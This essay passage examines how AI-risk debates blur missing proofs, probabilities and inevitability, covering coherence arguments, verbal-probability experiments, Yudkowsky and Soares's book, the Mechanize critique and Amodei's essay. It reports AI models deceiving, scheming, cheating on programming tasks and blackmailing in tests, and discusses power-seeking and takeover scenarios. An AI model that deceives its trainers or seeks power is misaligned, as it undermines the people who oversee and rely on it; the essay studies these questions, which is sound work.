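The AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel had made a more careful version of this inference in June 2022, in a post about how far people should defer to Yudkowsky's estimates of AI risk. He listed cases in which Yudkowsky seemed to have been overconfident. One was Yudkowsky's use of coherence arguments, which Garfinkel counted against him because of Shah's rebuttal. Garfinkel concluded that Yudkowsky's risk estimates deserved no more weight than those of other established researchers.

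If a proof fails, we have reason to trust someone's certainty about its conclusion less, but only if they relied on the proof. If Yudkowsky instead thought that training and competition would probably produce coherent agents, Shah's rebuttal doesn't reveal a mistake in Yudkowsky's reasoning.

The commenter who brought up the Arbital entry in 2019 had warned critics to be careful not to misinform people outside a technical field about how often someone makes technical errors, because those people depend on reputation to judge claims. After Garfinkel's post appeared, Shah and one other person pointed out a more favourable reading of Yudkowsky's argument. Garfinkel was unsure whether that reading was correct, but wrote that a second version of the post would add caveats to the example or leave it out. Garfinkel had said from the start that the examples were cherry-picked, and still thought that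 the rest of the record suggested a bias towards dramatic predictions.

Shah's rebuttal showed only that a conclusion doesn't follow from some axioms. A reader could infer from it that a prominent believer in the conclusion reasons badly, give less weight to that person's forecast, and end up with a lower estimate of the probability of catastrophe. A sceptic about coherence in advanced AI called it a serious mistake to treat an argument against coherence as an argument against AI risk, but an understandable one, because people who warn about the risk talk about coherence so much.

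### Why a denial sounds like a forecast

Rejecting a conclusion because an argument for it fails is a fallacy. Someone who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes uses an invalid method but gets the correct answer, 1/4. Few people would defend the fallacy in this form, so we need to explain why people commit it in practice.

People read "not required" as "will not happen" partly because they tend to hear "if" as "only if". The linguists Michael Geis and Arnold Zwicky pointed out in 1971 that "If you mow the lawn, I'll give you five dollars" invites the listener to infer that they won't get the money if they don't mow the lawn. In reasoning experiments, researchers give people a rule, "if A, then B", tell them that A is false, and ask whether B must be false too. In a 2001 meta-analysis by Schroyens and colleagues, a little over half of participants accepted this invalid inference.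 Somebody who has learned "if the theorem applies, AI will have goals" may likewise conclude that AI will not have goals when they learn that the theorem doesn't apply.

The word "imply" also encourages this misreading. If "imply" means "make likely", then "coherence arguments do not imply goals" says that the arguments don't make goals likely. This is already more than Shah meant, and it is roughly how Grace understood the title. Readers then tend to take "not likely" to mean "unlikely". "It isn't likely to rain" literally leaves room for a 50 percent chance, but we normally use it to say that it will probably stay dry. Linguists call this *neg-raising*, because the "not" is understood as applying to "rain" but appears earlier in the sentence. It doesn't usually happen with words for certainty, since "it isn't certain to rain" doesn't mean that it is certain to stay dry. "Entail" works like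 "certain" in this respect, which is a good reason to prefer it to "imply".

Listeners also consider why a speaker said something. If we ask whether Ana is coming to dinner and her flatmate says "She doesn't have to", we conclude that she probably isn't, because a flatmate who expected her would have said so. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that we draw such inferences because we assume speakers are trying to be relevant and as informative as the conversation requires.

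This kind of inference is often reasonable. Suppose that half of the people who notice a flaw in an argument expect its conclusion with a probability of 80 percent, and the other half with a probability of only 10 percent. Believers publish the flaw 20 percent of the time and doubters 60 percent of the time. When a rebuttal appears, the chance that its author is a doubter is

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75.

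The listener's best guess at the author's own forecast is then 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 80 = 27.5 percent, down from 45 percent before the rebuttal. This guess is too low when the author is a believer who cares whether arguments are valid. Shah was such an author, but readers could not tell this from the title.

### Experiments on negative phrases

In *Yes, but it is uncertain* (1995), the psychologists Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun asked people to add a reason to unfinished sentences that described an event as possible, doubtful, uncertain and so on. After positive phrases such as "it is possible", people mostly explained why the event might happen. After negative ones such as "it is uncertain" or "it is not certain", they mostly explained why it might not. The size of the probability doesn't determine which kind of reason people give. An event that is "not quite certain" may be rather likely,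 but the phrase still makes people think of what could prevent it.

In *The directionality of verbal probability expressions* (1999), Teigen and Brun tested whether this affects decisions. Students read about Marianne, who suffers from migraines and is considering a long and expensive new treatment. They had to advise her on the basis of the doctors' opinion, which came in three versions:

| What the doctors say about the treatment helping | Students who advise her to try it |
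|---|---|
| There is "some possibility" | More than 90% |
| The probability is about 30 to 35 percent | A little under 60% |
| It is "quite uncertain" | About a third |

People who translate the two phrases into numbers put both at roughly 30 to 35 percent, so the students had the same information in each version. Changing only the phrase shifted the advice by more than half of the students.

The students gave advice and did not estimate a probability, so a negative phrase may change what readers do about an outcome without changing how likely they think it is. Someone could finish Shah's post with the same forecast as before and still feel that the matter was less urgent.

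Negative phrases also carry information about what the speaker previously expected. Honda and Yamagishi (2017) found that speakers tend to choose them when a probability is lower than some reference point, and that listeners can infer the reference point from the choice. This fits Shah's remark about the intended audience. A reader who is 99 percent sure because of a theorem should become less sure on reading "theorems don't show this", but a reader who is 60 percent sure for other reasons has no reason to change their estimate.

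These experiments used everyday events and short phrases. Teigen and Brun did not test "does not entail", and people who read technical posts about AI may be better than most at distinguishing a missing proof from a low probability. The exchange between Grace and Shah shows that even specialists sometimes confuse the two.

### Wording that keeps the two apart

Someone writing a rebuttal can state their own probability alongside it. In the example of the believers and doubters, this would replace the listener's guess of 27.5 percent with the correct 80 percent. The migraine experiment gives some support to using a number, since the numerical version produced advice between the two verbal extremes. The number also has to be easy to find. Shah's post contained a concession about what people would build, but it was in the middle of the text and gave no probability, and the fuller discussion came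 a month later.

Titles need particular care, because many people read nothing else. *The effects of subtle misinformation in news headlines* (Ullrich Ecker and colleagues, 2014) found that a misleading headline affected what people remembered and inferred even when they read the whole, accurate article. A title or heading can state how strong the claim is, as AI Impacts did in the headings of the summary page that Grace wrote after the exchange with Shah. One heading says that coherence "doesn't logically require" goal-directedness, and another says that increasing coherence "seems likely to be associated" with more of it, so a reader who skims the headings gets both claims. Shah read the page and had no corrections.

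An older remedy is to give words such as "likely" fixed ranges of probability. In 1951, American intelligence analysts warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, who was in charge of such estimates, later asked the analysts what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) tries to prevent such disagreement by defining "likely" as a probability of at least 66 percent and "very likely" as at least 90 percent.

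Definitions alone don't work very well. David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por (2009) asked 223 volunteers to interpret sentences from IPCC reports. Their interpretations were too close to the middle of the probability scale, even when they had the definitions in front of them. They did better when each sentence also gave the numerical range, as in "very likely (greater than 90 percent)". Budescu and colleagues found the same pattern in a later study across 24 countries and 17 languages.

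A scale of this kind defines how probable "unlikely" is, but the word still draws more attention to why something won't happen than "a 20 percent chance" does. The scale also has no entry for "not required", because that isn't a probability. An author who says that an outcome is not required therefore also needs to say how likely it is. For example, the author could write, "No theorem shows that an advanced AI system must pursue long-range goals. I think there is an 80 percent chance that companies will build some that do, because customers want systems that can finish long jobs."

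## How forecasts come to be read as proofs

Readers also make the opposite mistake of hearing that an outcome is inevitable when someone says that it is very likely. Some have read *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, this way. "It" is superintelligence, a mind much more capable than any human at almost every kind of prediction and planning. One sympathetic reviewer agreed with the thesis but would have added "probably" before "dies".

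### What Yudkowsky and Soares claim

In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares write that the book's title "isn't intended to communicate complete certitude". They compare it to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison. Nobody would take the shout to mean that even a brilliant doctor couldn't save the friend. Yudkowsky and Soares still expect people to die "with very high probability" unless the international community intervenes.

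Yudkowsky and Soares's claim is also conditional. In their book, they limit it to a superintelligence built with anything like present techniques and understanding. Suppose a forecaster gives a 95 percent chance that such a system would kill everyone, but only a 50 percent chance that anybody will build one. The chance of this disaster is then about 48 percent. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to reduce the chance that anybody builds one. Anyone who reports them as saying that AI will inevitably destroy humanity has turned a high probability into a necessity and left out the condition.

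They are open about how much they can't predict:

| Question | Yudkowsky and Soares's answer |
|---|---|
| When will superintelligence arrive? | They don't know. |
| How will events unfold on the way there? | This is harder to predict than where they lead. |
| What exactly will it want? | This is "practically impossible to predict". |
| Will it want what we want? | This is "vanishingly unlikely", however people train it. |
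| Could it kill everyone if it tried? | Yes. |
| Would everyone die? | This is an "easy call". |

The case depends on the last three answers and on the expectation that a superintelligence would use up the Earth's resources for its own ends. That expectation requires a strong form of instrumental convergence, which Thorstad thinks nobody has established and which Tarsney thinks may have limited predictive value.

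### Lottery tickets and ice cubes

In their introduction, Yudkowsky and Soares prepare for the objection that it is odd to call an AI's preferences unpredictable and then predict that they won't match ours. Quirk, in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, considers this passage one of the book's strongest. One of their examples of a predictable fact involves a lottery ticket. If a lottery draws six numbers out of 49, nobody knows which will come up, but a single ticket has only one chance in about 14 million of matching them all, so we can safely predict that it will lose.

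We can confidently predict that a lottery ticket will lose because we know how the draw works. If the ticket holder's cousin secretly controlled the machine, we could infer very little from the number of possible combinations. Like the cousin, AI developers are trying to get a particular result, though they may be bad at it. So to show that a good result is "vanishingly unlikely", one has to show how little control they have. Yudkowsky and Soares try to do this partly by comparing training to evolution, but the comparison shows only that selection can miss its target, not how often training will.

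Another comparison in the book makes its forecast easy to mistake for a law of nature. We can't follow every molecule in an ice cube, but we know that it will melt in hot water. I'd Rather Be Writing's *Book review* repeats this and adds that the specifics don't matter if the outcome is "thermodynamically inevitable". In physics, even melting is only overwhelmingly probable. Physicists can calculate that probability from a well-tested theory, whereas nobody has a comparable theory of what trained systems will want. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) stays closer to the book's wording, calling loss of control the "default outcome" and an "easy call".

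### "Inevitably" and "with very high probability"

The harshest criticism of the book came from the founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all valuable work. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on vague theory and parables to "prove their case". One of the book's three parts is a story about a fictional AI called Sable. The chapter arguing that AIs will have the wrong motives includes a dialogue between two aliens and a series of scenes at an imaginary company but, according to the Mechanize founders, effectively no empirical research.

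At the end of the essay, Barnett and colleagues contrast specific, observable risks with the conclusion that "AI will inevitably kill all humans with very high probability". This phrase combines a claim of certainty with a claim of high probability, and Yudkowsky and Soares make only the second. But most of the essay would still apply without the word "inevitably". A forecast of 95 percent also needs a great deal of support, and Yudkowsky and Soares can't supply it by pointing out that they didn't claim certainty.

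The main complaint is that no test could disprove the theory. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence of its motives, because developers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that we could argue the same way about a coworker who brings cookies to the office, who might be generous or might be trying to poison everyone. We rightly dismiss the idea of poisoning unless we have specific evidence of a plot.

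Yudkowsky and Soares cite bad behaviour as evidence, including blackmail in tests, cheating on programming tasks and an episode in which xAI's Grok called itself "MechaHitler". It can be reasonable to give such cases more weight than friendly ones. Suppose alien and benign motives are equally likely, and a model behaves well in 90 percent of tests if its motives are alien and in 95 percent if they are benign. One good result then lowers the probability of alien motives from 50 to 49 percent, while one bad result raises it to 67 percent. If the tests are independent, though, about 13 good results cancel out one bad one, so we need to know how often models misbehave.

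Barnett and colleagues say bad behaviour is rare. They also think Yudkowsky and Soares's examples are distinctly human, since Hitler was a person and people blackmail one another. If models with humanlike motives would misbehave as often as models with alien ones, a bad result doesn't favour either theory. One reader replied that motives needn't be alien to be dangerous, because a superintelligent human might also be a disaster. Another answered that this was not the book's argument. Yudkowsky and Soares say in *Resources for Introduction* that they wrote the book to cover their entire core argument, so it is fair to judge their case by it.

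### Whether structural arguments count

In April 2026, one commenter on an Effective Altruism Forum repost of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objected to the idea that only empirical evidence counts. Another wrote that "logical chains and structural arguments are still valid epistemic tools". This commenter argued that some dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable. If a person can think of a way for a model to deceive its trainers, a superhuman model might think of it too, even if present models can't. The commenter added that when researchers produce such behaviour in a laboratory, critics dismiss the set-up as artificial, although its purpose was "just to show plausibility not prove it".

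This is a good answer to anyone who accepts only experiments. But it defends the claim that deception by a future model is plausible, which is much weaker than the claim that everyone will almost certainly die. Barnett and colleagues had not ruled out theory altogether. They said it would be unreasonable to demand an actual hostile superintelligence as evidence, and asked instead for a theory with support from systems that people can test. Both sides therefore accept theoretical arguments but disagree about how much confidence an untested one deserves.

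A reviewer in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called the thesis of Yudkowsky and Soares's book "unproven" because it depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system. Every forecast is unproven until the event, so this alone is a weak objection. The open questions matter because they lower the probability of the thesis. If it requires the pessimistic answer to all three, and each answer has a probability of 80 percent given the ones before it, the probability of all three is 51 percent. For the combined probability to be 95 percent, each would need a probability of about 98 percent.

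The dispute about practice on weaker systems also mixes a claim about what is required with a forecast. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers must get alignment right before an AI is strong enough to kill everyone, because after that a failure would be final. Barnett and colleagues reply that cars and planes became safer through trial and error, and that language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5. They expect AI systems to spend a long time being hard to shut off but unable to take over the world, as Microsoft is now.

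If AI keeps improving until some system could defeat humanity, then logically one such system has to come first, however long the middle period before it. It doesn't follow that lessons from the middle period will fail when that system arrives. Whether they carry over is an engineering question, and we can't answer it from the definition of "first" or the history of aviation.

Elsewhere, Barnett has said that several people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares is president, seem to think doom this century is more than 80 percent likely without a global pause. Barnett's own estimate is below 20 percent. Although these estimates are very far apart, both are forecasts.

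### Three claims in Amodei's essay

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, considers two opposite views about whether powerful AI would turn against people. The first is that this can't happen, because developers train models to do what people ask. Amodei rejects this view because models have already deceived, schemed and cheated in tests. The second is that training will "inevitably" lead powerful systems to seek power, because power helps with so many of their training tasks. Amodei thinks that people who hold this second view mistake "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for "definitive proof".

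The essay contains three claims that are easy to run together:

1. The argument from incentives is not a proof.
2. Misalignment is not "inevitable, or even probable, from first principles".
3. Misalignment is still "a real risk with a measurable probability of happening".

A person who expects catastrophe with 95 percent confidence can accept the first claim, as long as they have other reasons for their confidence. The second claim is stronger, because an argument can make something probable without proving it, but it concerns only what we can learn from first principles. A forecaster might put misalignment at 30 percent from abstract reasoning alone, then raise this to 60 percent after seeing experiments with deceptive models. This forecaster agrees with all three claims and still thinks misalignment is more likely than not. The third claim is compatible with both 60 percent and 1 percent,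 since Amodei doesn't give a number.

Later in the essay, Amodei sums up his position by denying both that disaster is certain and that "something will go wrong by default". The second denial is broader than his earlier one because it omits "from first principles", so he is now rejecting the forecast whatever the argument for it. He may well believe both versions. But his main objection to the pessimists is that nobody can work out in advance what such complicated training will produce, and this is an equally good reason to doubt that things will go right by default.

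Amodei prefers what he calls a "more moderate and more robust version" of the pessimistic view. In this version, models develop many strange behaviours, some of which will be coherent and persistent, and some destructive. A model might, for example, imitate the rebellious AIs in science fiction, or conclude that it is playing a video game in which it has to defeat everyone else. Amodei says we can see that the combination is dangerous without knowing which of these will happen or claiming that any of them definitely will.

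He himself uses the language of necessity about AI progress. He writes that if the present trend continues, it "cannot possibly be more than a few years" before AI surpasses humans at essentially everything. He adds that the trend may not continue, so his forecast is conditional, like the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and readers can just as easily forget the condition.

### Pessimists without names

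Amodei doesn't say who believes that disaster is inevitable. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a long reply to the essay, Zvi Mowshowitz accuses him of attacking a straw man and quotes Harlan Stewart's similar complaint that AI companies avoid naming the critics they dismiss. Yudkowsky and Soares, at least, don't fit the description, because they say they aren't certain. Amodei may have had others in mind, since he also criticises sensational social media accounts from 2023 and 2024. He uses "doomerism" both for the belief that doom is inevitable and for thinking about AI in a "quasi-religious way". One reader who shared his main concerns objected that a person can reasonably consider an AI takeover very likely without believing it is inevitable or thinking about AI in a quasi-religious way.

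Stewart accuses the industry of demanding "definitive proof" that AI will destroy the world before it changes course. This doesn't fit Amodei well, since he writes that a "credible risk" is enough for Anthropic to accept significant costs, though he wants stronger evidence before governments impose stricter rules. Each side accuses the other of relying on a standard of proof that the other rejects, and neither needs proof to argue for precautions, because even a 10 percent chance of a fatal outcome can justify them.

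The more substantial complaint is about goals. Amodei says that the pessimists assume an AI with "a single, coherent, narrow goal", whereas real models have a wide range of humanlike motives. Yudkowsky replies, in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, that the number of goals "bears zero relevance to anything". Writers on AI risk imagined a machine whose only goal is making paperclips because a single goal is simpler to explain. A machine with the goal of making both paperclips and staples has just as much use for more steel.

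That deals with "single" and "narrow". But a machine that adds up points for paperclips, staples and a hundred other things still maximises one utility function. Amodei also doubts that models pursue goals so cleanly, and Yudkowsky doesn't address this in his reply. Mowshowitz does, arguing that a system guided by virtues or rules would also find power useful, and that a sufficiently advanced AI will outgrow its psychological complexity. The second point is a forecast about systems that don't yet exist, and evidence about present models can't settle it.

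Mowshowitz then makes his own claim of inevitability. He writes that even if no particular copy of an AI has to become misaligned, it is "completely inevitable as a default" that some will, and that this will make some of them fitter and more dangerous. The claim that some copies will become misaligned is plausible if there are many copies and they fail independently. With a million copies and a one in 100,000 chance for each, the chance that at least one fails is 99.995 percent. But copies of the same model may succeed or fail together, in which case the chance could be as low as one in 100,000. Amodei also warns that systems with similar training may fail in similar ways.

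### What powerful systems need

A discussion on LessWrong shows what people still disagree about when they separate these claims. One reader called Amodei's criticism of the pessimists false or a non sequitur. The reader argued that power-seeking is a fact about how the world works, observable in economics, biology and computer security, and that the mildness of present AI systems doesn't refute it.

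A second reader thought that the first had misunderstood Amodei. The second reader said that Amodei accepts that there are incentives to seek power, and denies only that they must become an AI's strongest motivation. For example, a programming agent might recognise that taking over the world would improve its chances of finishing a piece of software. It could still just write the software, because training had shaped it to write code and not to maximise the chance that the code exists.

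The first reader answered that this wasn't the point, and that Amodei's real mistake was failing to learn from how the rest of the world works. This reader had already proposed a replacement for the argument Amodei criticised, claiming that a system won't be powerful enough for what people want from it unless power-seeking emerges in some form. The reader added that if somebody does build a system that is both powerful enough and safe, someone else can build a stronger one that seeks power, probably with less effort.

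This replacement contains its own necessity claim, that sufficiently powerful systems have to seek power in some form. This is close to the claim that no system can be very capable without pursuing goals. The first reader said we can know how powerful and natural the pursuit of outcomes is without considering AI at all, but didn't spell out the argument. The second reader pointed to evidence on both sides. People couldn't have reached the Moon without reasoning from goals to means, yet experts in many fields mostly rely on trained habits, and language models seem to do the same. This reader thought there might be considerable freedom in how far future systems reason from goals to means, but wouldn't want to risk building one based on that argument.

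The first reader accepted that power-seeking might not emerge from current training methods, at least for a while, but said that this would change nothing. The two had stopped arguing about whether Amodei had denied that incentives exist, but they still disagreed about whether developers could go on shaping systems by habit as they became more powerful. The second reader accepted that power-seeking systems might be stronger than others, but said that the recklessness of the people who would build them was a separate argument. This argument, which is about selection, could justify serious concern even if powerful systems don't have to seek power.
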